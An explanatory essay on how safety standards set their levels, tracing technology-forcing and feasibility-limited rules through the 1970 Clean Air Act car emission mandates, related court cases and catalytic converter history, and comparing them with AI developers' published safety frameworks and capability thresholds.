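# Technology-forcing and feasibility-limited standards as models for AI safeguards

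## Where the level of a safety standard comes from

A safety standard is a rule that limits how much of a hazard a firm may create or specifies what protection it must provide. Most standards contain a number, such as grams of carbon monoxide per mile from a tailpipe or micrograms of dust in a cubic metre of factory air. Lawmakers have taken very different approaches to choosing that number. In the United States, the Clean Air Act of 1970 ordered cuts in car exhaust although nobody was sure how carmakers could achieve them. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of the same year required the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible".

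Developers of advanced AI systems now publish policies in which they promise stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, but some of those safeguards may not exist when the models do. Whoever writes such a policy faces a similar choice between basing the level of protection on the danger and basing it on what engineers can currently deliver.

### Four ways to choose the number

A hypothetical plant that emits 100 units of a pollutant a year illustrates the differences. The best control on the market would cut that to 20. The neighbours stay healthy only if the plant emits 5 or fewer.

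A regulator who looks only at the doctors' finding writes a limit of 5. This is a harm-based standard, set at the level that protects people whether or not anyone can achieve it. The Clean Air Act's national air-quality standards work this way. They must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost and Benefit Considerations in Clean Air Act Regulations* (2017) recounts that the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may not consider cost when it sets them. A harm-based limit doesn't always require new technology. If the doctors had settled on 30, the plant's owner could have bought the control already on the market.

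A technology-forcing standard sets a level that existing technology cannot yet meet and a date for meeting it. The regulator might give the plant five years to get down to 5. Sources disagree about how much evidence the regulator needs beforehand. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) confines the term to technologies that engineers have already shown to be feasible in an experiment or a pilot, so a test rig would already have to reach 5. The U.S. Supreme Court took a broader view in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), saying that Congress meant to make firms develop devices that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible". The level often comes from a finding of harm. Kramer's *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments* describes the 1970 law as using health-based standards to force technology. But a regulator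 could also require the plant to get down to 10, based on an engineer's guess about what five years of work might produce.

To set a feasibility-limited standard, an agency works out which controls an industry can achieve, technologically and economically, and then chooses the most protective level within those limits, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group of legal scholars. For the plant, that level is 20, provided the industry can afford it. A regulator who instead copies the figure from the cleanest plants already running is writing a best-performer standard, which is closely related. The risk that remains with the required controls in place is called the residual risk, and regulators sometimes accept it knowingly. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited cotton dust in yarn mills to 200 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978, it recognised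 that some workers would still develop byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. It rejected a union's proposal of 100 because that limit was beyond the industry's technical capabilities, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981).

Finally, a regulator can choose the level with the largest net benefit, meaning total benefits minus total costs. This method needs more numbers. Suppose each unit above 5 does $1 million of damage to health a year. A cheap filter would bring the plant to 40 for $20 million a year and prevent $60 million of damage, a net benefit of $40 million. The best control would cost $45 million and prevent $80 million, a net benefit of $35 million. The regulator therefore picks 40, even though 20 is achievable. If the damage is $2 million a unit, the net benefits become $100 million for the filter and $115 million for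 the best control, and the limit drops to 20. The limit therefore depends on the dollar value placed on harm to health, and critics of the EPA's analyses have attacked the value the agency places on avoiding a premature death.

With damage at $1 million a unit, the four rules treat the plant as follows.

| Source of the level | Limit | Units above the healthy level | When the plant must close |
|---|---|---|---|
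| Harm alone, in force at once | 5 | None | Immediately, since no control reaches 5 |
| Forced future technology, due in five years | 5 | Up to 95 until the date, none afterwards | In five years, if nobody has invented the control |
| Present feasibility | 20 | 15, for as long as the limit stands | Never for lack of technology; only if the owner cannot or will not install the control |
| Costs against benefits | 40 | 35, for as long as the limit stands | Only if the owner cannot or will not pay for the filter |

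Real statutes mix these ways of setting a level. The Congressional Research Service reviewed 67 provisions of the Clean Air Act that authorise regulations and found that 34 mention cost or economic considerations, another eight imply them, and 25 do neither. Executive orders also require the EPA to estimate the costs and benefits of every economically significant rule, including rules whose level it may not base on cost. Readers therefore cannot tell how the EPA chose a limit just from the fact that it did a cost-benefit analysis.

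Some supporters of cost-benefit analysis object to feasibility-limited standards. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argued in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that the method "leads to both under- and overregulation". Driesen, a law professor who defends feasibility-based rules, set out to answer them. Both errors could arise at the plant. If each unit does $1 million of damage, moving from 40 to 20 costs an extra $25 million and prevents only $20 million of harm, yet a feasibility-limited standard requires it. If each unit does $50 million of damage, the 15 units left over would do $750 million of harm every year, perhaps more than the plant is worth, and the feasible limit would still be 20. Defenders reply that feasibility analysis avoids well-known pitfalls of cost-benefit analysis. Colburn, in *Technology-Based?*, doubts that the two methods are cleanly separate, because regulators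 who set limits by available technology have weighed costs all along, often in obscure ways.

### The date, the delay and the penalty

The effect of a limit depends heavily on when it applies, who can postpone it and what happens to a firm that misses it. A lawmaker can be strict on one of these and lenient on another.

A standard's deadline can matter more than its level. Suppose the forcing rule gives the plant five years to reach 5 units a year, with no interim limit. The plant emits a total of 500 units over those five years, then 5 a year. Under a feasibility-limited rule that takes effect at once, it emits 20 a year from the start. Even if the invention succeeds on time, the forcing rule takes almost 32 years to overtake the feasibility-limited one in total pollution. An interim limit of 20 removes this disadvantage, because the plant then emits 20 a year under either rule for the first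 five years and less under the forcing rule after that. Interim protection also matters for feasibility-limited rules. OSHA gave cotton mills four years to comply fully with its dust limits and required employers to supply respirators while they installed ventilation.

*Union Electric* shows that a strict limit can come with many provisions for delay. Under the 1970 Act, each state had to write a plan for meeting the national health standards for air within three years of the plan's approval. An electric utility with three coal-fired plants around St. Louis argued that Missouri's sulfur dioxide limits had become impossible to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that neither the EPA nor the courts could reject a state's plan as infeasible. It quoted the Senate committee's view that existing polluters should either meet the standard "or be closed down", and it observed in a footnote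 that no plan is literally infeasible, because a firm can always shut down.

The same opinion then listed ways a firm might avoid shutting down. A state could take an industry's difficulties into account when writing its plan, or grant a variance, which lets one plant exceed the limit for a time. The EPA could extend the three-year deadline by two years at a governor's request if the technology a source needed to comply was not available and the state provided reasonable interim controls. It could also postpone a compliance date by one year, but only if the plant's continued operation was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. Finally, the EPA could order a violator to comply by a "reasonable" new date, taking account of good-faith efforts, instead of seeking penalties in court.

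Kramer calls the result of the 1970 strategy "all-or-nothing," a choice between developing the technology and shutting down. That describes the limits fairly but overstates the rule as a whole, given the reliefs that the U.S. Supreme Court listed, although states had no duty to grant any of them. Whether a plant must close also depends on the penalty. If the only penalty for missing the limit of 5 is a fine of $10 million a year, and the invented plant earns more than that, its owner can pay the fine and go on emitting 100 units. The plant closes only if the law requires closure or sets a fine large enough to force it.

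### Results and devices

A regulator must also choose whether to prescribe a result or a piece of equipment. Under a performance standard, the plant may emit no more than 20 units, and the owner can meet that limit by fitting the control, changing the raw material or making less of the product. Under a design standard, the owner must install a particular device. Usage varies, and *Environmental Policy Tools* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, the research agency that then advised Congress, uses "design standard" for a limit derived from the state of the art and calls a mandatory device a "technology specification".

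Inspectors can verify a device by looking at it, but they have to measure a result. The Office of Technology Assessment found that government and industry both saw the advantages of performance-based rules but often lacked the monitoring technology to use them. It also found that explicit device mandates were very rare in American environmental law, but that a limit based on a model technology becomes a device mandate in practice when a firm has great difficulty proving that its own alternative works as well.

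Whether a rule names a device or sets a limit affects invention. A technology-forcing rule more or less has to be a performance standard, which sets a limit, because no regulator can name a device that nobody has built. The National Research Council's definition therefore includes the words "unspecified technology". A feasibility-limited rule can take either form. If it names a device, the owner complies by running it, even if it works badly and the plant still emits 30 units. If it sets a limit of 20, the owner has a reason to look for a cheaper way to reach 20, but little reason to pay for research into reaching 5.

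### The same structure in AI safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one. Many of the measures are voluntary, though the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require such frameworks. Typically, the developer names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and tests its models for it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, has a threshold for a model that can automate cyberattacks from end to end against reasonably well-defended targets. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, such as security against theft of the model or controls on what users can do with it, before training it further or deploying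 it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes this pattern in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not every framework follows it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of twelve policies, nine of which had capability thresholds, nine conditions for halting deployment and eight conditions for halting development.

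A model may cross a threshold before anyone can build the safeguard that the framework requires. This could well happen with security, since some critical protections against model theft, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The developer then has three choices. It can pause, as the plant closes when it cannot reach 5. It can keep the requirement, hold the model back and try to invent the safeguard, which is what a technology-forcing rule is meant to bring about. Or it can lower the requirement to what it can achieve and accept the remaining risk, as a feasibility-limited rule does. A developer may also have a better reason to lower a requirement, such as evidence that the danger is smaller than it had thought. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier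 Safety Frameworks* (2025), allowed for this with some capabilities still under study. By the time models had them, a stricter standard might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. An outsider may struggle to tell such a harm-based revision from a retreat to what is feasible. Competition also gives developers a reason to retreat. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable triggers, the others come under pressure to match it.

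## How the Clean Air Act demanded controls that did not yet exist

Before 1970, federal limits on car exhaust could be only as strict as existing controls could meet. The health department set them under a 1965 law, and progress was slow. The department's secretary complained to Congress in 1967 that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until some regulation gave it a pull, as Judge Leventhal (1973) recounted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls, and the parties settled. Tying limits to existing controls gave carmakers an incentive to delay, because a company that invented a better control would face a stricter limit.

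### A number, a date and one year's grace

On the last day of 1970, Congress wrote emission cuts for cars into the statute itself. Section 202(b) of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-604* (1970) required carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) to fall by at least 90% from the levels allowed for 1970 models, starting with the 1975 model year. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by at least 90% a year later, from the average actual emissions of 1971 cars, which the EPA had to measure using cars that no nitrogen oxide standard covered.

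The EPA had 180 days to turn the percentages into limits. In June 1971 it set them at 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide. It also set an interim limit of 3.0 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides in 1975 models, ahead of the 90% cut in 1976. Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first, so a control that wore out sooner would not meet the standard.

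The EPA had no power to soften the 90% cuts. It could only grant a suspension, which postponed them by one year. Carmakers could apply from January 1972 for the 1975 limits and from January 1973 for the nitrogen oxide limit, and the EPA had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could say yes only if it found all of the following:

- The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
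- The industry had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The applicant had established that effective controls were not available, or had not been available for long enough to meet the date.
- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information before the EPA indicated that the technology was available.

The law therefore required a company asking for relief to prove that the technology was missing, and the Academy served as a check on the company's claims. The Academy was to report to the EPA and Congress every six months on whether carmakers could meet the limits. The EPA could use its legal powers to obtain information and test results from companies for the study. It could not grant a suspension if the Academy found that the technology existed, and it could still refuse one on other grounds if the Academy found that the technology did not exist.

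If a carmaker won a one-year suspension, the EPA had to set interim limits at the greatest degree of control achievable with available technology, taking cost into account. The carmaker would therefore face a feasibility-limited standard for that year. The original limit would then apply, and the law allowed no second postponement.

### Why the court sent back the EPA's refusal

Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. After two weeks of hearings, the EPA refused them all. It had data on 500 test vehicles, of which only one, a Chrysler, had met both limits. None had completed the full test of 50,000 miles with the proposed 1975 controls. Even the Chrysler passed only because the EPA left out some high readings, which it blamed on engine malfunctions.

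The EPA based its case on a prediction of a car's emissions at 50,000 miles. It multiplied the car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when a new engine is broken in, by a "deterioration factor". It also adjusted for lead in petrol, for differences between prototypes and production cars, and for one replacement of the catalytic converter, a device that turns pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases.

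The deterioration factor alone could determine whether a car was predicted to meet the limit. The EPA calculated a factor of 0.80 for Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, which meant the controls would get better with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 with the EPA's factor, well inside the limit, and at 0.75 with the Academy's, almost twice the limit. The EPA never explained why Ford's controls would not deteriorate. GM had done little testing of the type of converter the EPA thought best, so the EPA took the exhaust of a GM car with no converter and calculated what a converter tested mainly on Fords would have removed. The EPA therefore based its prediction for the three big companies on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

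In February 1973 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. But Judge Leventhal rejected the carmakers' argument that "available" meant available when they applied, because their own engineers admitted that they could keep improving the controls during the two years or so of preparation for production. The EPA could count on that progress if it had reason to expect it. Leventhal also agreed with the EPA that the law did not protect every model. If the industry could meet the basic demand for new cars, buyers might have to accept fewer models and engines, although the EPA still had to explain how it knew that the industry could retool in time.

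The companies won because the EPA did not prove that its method of prediction was reliable. The burden fell on the EPA because the companies had submitted all the available test data, which showed that they could not yet comply, and the EPA's only answer was its prediction. The Academy's report made the method harder to defend. It had concluded in January 1972 that the necessary technology "is not available at this time", but that the larger manufacturers might still succeed under certain conditions, including catalyst replacement, suitable fuel and averaging emissions across production cars. The EPA relied on that possibility without accepting the averaging. In Leventhal's view, the EPA could disagree with the Academy, but it could not change the report's assumptions without saying so.

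How much proof the court should demand depended on which mistake would do more harm. The court first considered a suspension that turned out to be unnecessary. The Academy expected such a suspension to have little effect on total emissions, even without interim limits, because the rules for 1974 cars already required cuts of 80% in hydrocarbons and 69% in carbon monoxide compared with uncontrolled cars. Interim limits would shrink the effect further.

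| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 standards | 3.4 | 39.0 |
| Ford's proposal for 1975 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| Academy's interim proposal, no catalyst replacement | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| Academy's interim proposal, one catalyst replacement | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 1975 standards | 0.41 | 3.4 |

On these figures, the Academy's stricter proposal would have achieved about 87% of the planned reduction from the 1974 limit to the 1975 limit for hydrocarbons, and 92% for carbon monoxide. Requiring the full reduction might even have raised total emissions, because the Academy expected the 1975 controls to make cars stall and hesitate, which could have led buyers to keep their older, dirtier cars for longer.

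The opposite mistake was to refuse a suspension and then find that the carmakers could not comply. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearings that this mistake was safer, because the agency could relax the limits if nobody could meet them in 1975, but could hardly withdraw a suspension on which companies had already relied. Leventhal thought a late relaxation would do serious damage. Ford appeared to be ahead of GM. If GM failed at the last minute, the EPA would probably lower the standard to what GM could manage, after Ford had already equipped its factories to build cleaner cars. Those cars would also drive worse, so Ford would lose customers because it had complied.

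He concluded that wrongly refusing the suspension carried the greater risk. The companies therefore had to show only that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, and the EPA's prediction was not reliable enough to outweigh their tests. This reasoning accounts well for the cost of changing course late, but less fully for the rewards of getting ahead. An early suspension spares the leader the cost of new production lines but reduces the return on the research that put it ahead. Ford itself was among the companies asking for the suspension.

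The comparison also depended on the delay lasting only a year. Leventhal stressed that nothing in his opinion supported further suspensions, and he described the one-year exception as a "safety valve" that made it easier to hold firm on the standard. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before the agency decided.

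The court did not grant the suspension, because the EPA had not yet ruled on good faith or the public interest. It gave the agency 60 days to decide again. The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) is dated 11 April, the sixtieth day. The National Research Council records that the dates for the 90% cuts were later delayed.

### Infeasible plans are still valid plans

Congress let car companies plead infeasibility, but only through one carefully limited procedure. In *Union Electric*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not let a utility plead infeasibility against a state's air-quality plan. The utility had missed the 30-day window for challenging Missouri's plan and had obtained temporary variances instead. It went to court two years after the EPA approved the plan, when some of the variances had expired.

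The justices began with the text of the law. Congress had listed eight criteria for approving a state plan, and feasibility was not among them. Elsewhere in the same law, including section 202(a) on vehicles, Congress had expressly told the EPA to consider technology and cost, so the omission looked deliberate. The legislative history supported the same reading. The House had wanted states to meet the health standards "within a reasonable time", but Congress adopted the Senate's three-year deadline, which was meant to apply whether or not states could meet it. Senator Edmund Muskie, who managed the bill, had warned that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

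Plans had to meet the standards "as expeditiously as practicable", which the justices read as tightening the three-year deadline. States had to finish sooner if they could, but difficulty did not entitle them to more time. The utility's supporters had cited the phrase, which sounds like a feasibility test. A state could also choose to force technology beyond what federal law required, accepting that it might lose an industry if the technology was never developed.

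If a polluter could raise infeasibility at this stage, a court might strike down a plan because the necessary equipment did not exist, before anyone had tried to build it. Congress had expected some plans to be infeasible when states proposed them. A polluter could still seek a variance or an extension, and the justices left open whether it could also use infeasibility as a defence if the government took it to court for a violation.

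### When the agency predicts the technology

Section 202(a) of the 1970 law offered a milder way to force technology. It gave the EPA general power to limit any pollutant from new vehicles that endangers public health or welfare, and left the agency to set the limits and their dates. A limit takes effect only after the time that the EPA finds necessary "to permit the development and application of the requisite technology", with appropriate consideration of cost. The EPA can therefore set a limit that current technology cannot meet, but only if it predicts that engineers will be able to meet it by the date it takes effect.

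The regulation of diesel soot shows how this works and how long it can take to start. In 1970 the Senate committee expected the EPA to use section 202(a) against soot once suitable measuring techniques existed, probably in 1972. By 1977 the agency had proposed only a smoke standard for heavy diesel vehicles, and Congress ordered it to act on heavy vehicles. The EPA proposed limits for diesel cars in 1979. Carmakers and an environmental group then challenged the final rules from opposite sides in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Mikva, 1981).

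The rules allowed diesel cars 0.60 grams of soot per mile from 1982 and 0.20 from 1985. Existing diesel cars emitted between 0.23 grams (a Volkswagen Rabbit) and 0.84 (an Oldsmobile). To bring the worst of them down to 0.20, the EPA relied mainly on the trap-oxidizer, an exhaust filter that periodically burns off the soot it has caught. Nobody had built one that lasted the required 50,000 miles. The most durable trap reported to the EPA had lasted 12,800 miles on an Opel and caught about 55% of the soot, in a test with no hills, no hard acceleration and no speeds above 45 miles per hour.

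GM argued that the EPA could not justify any limit based on such a device, whatever its effective date, until researchers knew more. Mikva answered that if courts demanded as much certainty about future technology as about current technology, the EPA could not set a limit until the technology existed. He required only that the agency answer any theoretical objections to the device, identify the major steps still needed to perfect it, and give plausible reasons for believing that industry could complete each step in time. The agency did not have to solve the engineering problems itself or rebut speculation about unspecified difficulties.

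The EPA passed this test. It said that engineers still had to develop a durable filter material, a way to ignite the soot and an automatic control for the burning, and GM agreed that these were the areas that needed research. Several materials had caught soot well at first, and the field had advanced quickly in 18 months. GM itself had said that production for 1985 was possible. In its tests, GM had burned off soot by restricting the engine's air intake, which heats the exhaust, and its prototype already used a microprocessor to control the process.

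The court reviewed the EPA much less strictly than in 1973, even though the trap-oxidizer was further from working than the catalytic converter had been. Mikva mainly attributed the difference to time. The EPA had left two to two and a half years to finish the design and about the same amount of time to prepare for production. If its prediction failed, the agency could relax the limit before any company had committed its factories, so a company in Ford's position would not suffer. In 1973 production had been close, and the agency had also been reinterpreting tests that appeared to contradict its prediction.

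An agency that bases a standard on predicted technology must decide whose technology to consider, and the EPA chose the worst performer's. It set 0.20 as a level that even the dirtiest diesel could reach, because it did not want to force any diesel model off the market. Based on 1979 figures, the Oldsmobile needed to cut its emissions by 76%, while the Rabbit, already the cleanest, needed a cut of 13%. The environmental group wanted stricter limits for cleaner models. The EPA replied that these would add costs to low-polluting cars and help the dirty ones compete, and the court accepted the EPA's choice.

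### What gave the 1970 car standards their force

The 90% cuts worked differently because a carmaker could not lower them by persuading the EPA that they were too hard. At most, it could persuade the agency to delay the deadline by a year. A longer delay or a smaller cut required a new act of Congress. The fixed deadline mattered as much as the size of the cuts, since a company that could keep postponing the deadline would never have to comply.

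Congress also had outsiders judge the carmakers' claims that they could not meet the standards. The EPA decided whether to grant a suspension, the Academy supplied an independent study, and a court reviewed the EPA's decision. All three relied on test data that came mostly from the carmakers, but each could still reach a conclusion the carmakers disliked. Senator Bob Dole had proposed that Congress itself review suspension decisions, but the Senate voted this down.

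The U.S. Congress enforced the limits and their deadline with a ban on sales. A manufacturer could not sell a new car without an EPA certificate that it conformed to the limits, and the EPA could suspend or revoke the certificate if cars from the production line failed to conform. The penalty was up to $10,000 for each car sold in breach of the ban. The Academy estimated that the 1975 controls would add about $214 to the initial cost of a car compared with the previous system, so paying the maximum fine would not have been cheaper than complying.

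The ban was a less credible threat against the whole industry. If Ford, GM and Chrysler all failed, the EPA could in theory have halted most American car production, which by one senator's estimate supported about one job in seven. Leventhal thought the agency would undoubtedly never do so, and Muskie had told the Senate he expected Congress to step in first. A small manufacturer that fell behind its rivals had good reason to fear losing its market, but a large one could reasonably expect the government to give way. It could not know when that would happen or what limits it would have to meet instead.

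## What the vehicle mandates produced

Congress and the EPA postponed the 90% cuts five times between April 1973 and August 1977, so the limits took effect years late and the big carmakers never found out whether the government would halt their production. But the most important new control, the catalytic converter, arrived in the 1975 model year, the deadline Congress had originally set. Most new cars that year had one, though no 1974 model did.

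### Five postponements

William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, granted the one-year suspension on 11 April 1973, after the court had sent back his refusal. In July the agency gave carmakers an extra year for nitrogen oxides as well. It had no power to grant more until June 1974, when Congress, during the energy crisis, added a year for all three pollutants and let the EPA postpone the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits once more. The agency did so in March 1975, because it feared that catalysts were releasing sulfuric acid. By the summer of 1977, carmakers were about to launch 1978 models that met only the interim limits, and the law would have barred their sale. Congress delayed the deadlines again that August.

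| Decision | Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide cuts due | Nitrogen oxide cut due |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, December 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, April 1973 | 1976 | 1976 |
| EPA, July 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, June 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, March 1975 | 1978 | 1978 |
| Congress, August 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | 1981, with a weaker limit |

Carmakers still had to meet interim limits, which Ruckelshaus set for 1975 models at 1.5 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 15 for carbon monoxide. These were about half of what the 1974 rules allowed when measured by the same test. Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" even by these limits, and Henry Ford II promised to look for legal ways to soften them.

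The interim limits achieved 58% of the planned hydrocarbon reduction, measured from the 1974 limit to the 90% cut, and 53% of the planned carbon monoxide reduction. The stricter of the Academy's interim proposals would have gone much further. Over 50,000 miles, a car that emitted exactly the interim amounts released about 55 kilograms more hydrocarbons and 580 kilograms more carbon monoxide than one that met the original limits. Carmakers sold roughly ten million cars a year, and the interim hydrocarbon limit lasted five model years.

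The original hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile applied to 1980 models, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 applied to 1981 models, six years late. For nitrogen oxides, the original limit was 0.4 grams per mile in 1976, but the 1977 amendments replaced it with 1.0 in 1981. Congress returned to the original figure only in 1990, when it ordered a 60% cut from 1990 levels by 1994 (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell 2007, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*). A 60% cut from 1.0 gives 0.4, so that limit arrived 18 years late. EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change* lists 1981 as the year new cars first met the standards, but this refers to the amended standards.

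### Catalysts before the law strictly required them

The first catalytic converters passed exhaust over a bed containing small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium. These metals helped oxygen react with carbon monoxide and unburned fuel, leaving mostly carbon dioxide and water. Engineers call this an oxidation catalyst, or a two-way catalyst because it treats two pollutants. Lead from petrol made it less effective.

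Ruckelshaus expected most 1975 models outside California to meet the interim limits without a catalyst. He intended to require catalysts in California, which accounted for about 10% of national car sales. But 80.7% of new cars in the 1975 model year had an oxidation catalyst, according to figures in the National Research Council study. Even if every car sold in California had one, catalyst cars sold elsewhere must have made up about 70% of national sales.

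One likely reason is that carmakers had already spent the money, committing to factories and tools for the original deadline while engineers were still designing the converter. Ruckelshaus found in April 1973 that the companies applying for the suspension had made all the long-term commitments needed by then to put catalysts on every 1975 car. The deadline had therefore changed what the industry could build before Congress and the EPA abandoned it.

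The other likely reason is that catalysts made cars better to drive. From 1968 to 1974, carmakers had cut emissions by adjusting combustion in the engine, which worsened fuel economy and performance and led some owners to tamper with the controls. A catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so engineers could undo some of those adjustments. No one has separated the effects of the two, and they would have reinforced each other.

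Controlling nitrogen oxides required another invention, the three-way catalyst. It treats all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion, about 14.7 parts of air to one of petrol by weight. With too much air, it stops removing nitrogen oxides, and with too little, it stops removing the other two. Carmakers therefore added an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a small computer that continually corrected the fuel supply. The share of new cars with three-way catalysts or fuel injection rose from 4.6% in the 1980 model year to 69% in 1981, when the 1.0 limit took effect. The equipment was costly in both rounds, according to a study for the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution agency.

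### Starting with a tenth of the market

Ruckelshaus explained his change of mind in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973). By then he had better evidence that catalysts worked. Six cars in GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles; three met the 1975 limits at the end, and two more almost did. He judged that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass the official prototype tests.

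Ruckelshaus's main worry was production. Carmakers would need more than ten million catalysts for 1975, and neither they nor the catalyst companies had made them in large numbers. Carmakers had also skipped the usual step of trying a new part on a few models first. GM predicted serious unforeseen problems. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted such warnings from companies that wanted a delay, but two suppliers of catalyst parts gave similar warnings even though they would lose sales from a delay. He decided that a shortage of parts could stop assembly lines, and that this risk outweighed the "slight gain in air quality" from putting catalysts on every car a year earlier.

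He decided to require catalysts only in California, where carmakers would gain experience with them on a full range of models. The alternatives were to require them everywhere or to let the industry spend another year on tests. California had severe smog, its own enforcement system and large cities far from its borders. Federal law also let it set stricter vehicle standards than the rest of the country if the EPA granted a waiver.

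Ann Carlson, a law professor, argues in Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) that histories of the catalyst give California too little credit, and that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure. California had pioneered emission limits in the 1960s, and federal limits had usually followed at least a model year later. After the court's ruling, the state asked for stricter limits. Its hydrocarbon limit of 0.9 grams per mile was well below the national 1.5, but its proposed carbon monoxide limit of 17 was looser than the national 15. Ruckelshaus refused a waiver for the carbon monoxide limit and set a federal limit of 9 for cars shipped to the state, to make sure that they had catalysts. The rule that brought in catalysts was therefore partly California's and partly the EPA's.

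Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the Japanese company that made Mazda cars, had found ways to meet the limits without a catalyst. Honda, also Japanese, used a stratified-charge engine, in which a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture catches fire easily and then ignites a much leaner mixture in the rest of the cylinder, leaving less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. Toyo Kogyo used a rotary engine. In *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, the consumer advocate Nader cited EPA tests in which both companies met the 1975 standards, and mocked Detroit's carmakers for calling the standards impossible.

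Ruckelshaus agreed that these engines could meet the limits, but said the industry could not switch to them in time to supply more than a fraction of the demand for 1975 cars. Both men could be right, because Honda had shown that a car could meet the limit, while the EPA had to decide whether the industry could sell about ten million such cars in 1975. The suspension reduced Honda's reward for meeting the limit first, because rivals who could not reach 0.41 could go on selling cars at 1.5. Ruckelshaus hoped that buyers in California, where both companies sold a disproportionate share of their cars, would give the better engines an early test.

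### Why carmakers invested

If carmakers could expect delays, they had a reason to spend on lobbying instead of research. Gerard and Lave (2005), in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, examined why the 1970 law nevertheless led to new controls. In their case study, GM and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment, while Chrysler may have held back because it did not believe that the EPA would enforce the law. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), quoted in *Regulator credibility*, conclude that such laws are unlikely to work unless companies believe the regulator.

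Gerard and Lave also compared the emission limits with a second mandate on carmakers in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007). Federal safety officials ordered carmakers to fit "passive" protection, which in practice meant airbags, for front-seat passengers by July 1973 and for everyone by July 1974. That mandate did much worse than the emission limits. In an earlier version of the argument, Gerard and Lave attributed the difference to who could postpone the standard. The safety agency could delay its own rule, which made it easier for carmakers to pressure, while the EPA needed an act of Congress to delay the emission limits.

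This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The EPA itself granted three of the five postponements, though only under a limited power that Congress had given it. Congress's restrictions also left the agency with a threat so drastic that Chrysler could doubt the EPA would ever carry it out. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that the comparison assumes carmakers could have developed both technologies in the time allowed, and that it treats each technology as a "black box", leaving out how hard it was to perfect. If airbags were harder to get right, the agencies' credibility would explain less of the difference.

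In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of the strict limits using patents, interviews, engineers' conference papers and learning curves, which show how a technology improves with experience. They concluded that the limits played an important part in forcing innovation and in steering its later direction. Parts suppliers were important sources of invention in the 1970s, and carmakers gradually took over that role. The 2007 patent study also tracked individual firms under the standards enacted between 1970 and 1998, and found that American firms became more innovative relative to foreign ones.

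The patent results support the claim that regulation changed what firms worked on. They are weaker evidence about how much cleaner it made cars, because a patented invention may never be used in a production car. The studies count patents only from 1970, so they mostly compare stricter and looser periods under the mandate and are less useful for estimating what carmakers would have invented without one. The finding about American firms is also harder to interpret because foreign firms had to meet the same limits on cars they sold in the United States.

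### What the mandate can take credit for

The catalytic converter predates the 1970 law. The engineer Eugene Houdry built a rudimentary one in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined it and carmakers did not adopt it. A history by the Department of Transportation traces the three-way version to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the same decade. Besides stricter limits, the history gives several reasons why carmakers adopted this version, including cheaper components and a desire to protect their American sales.

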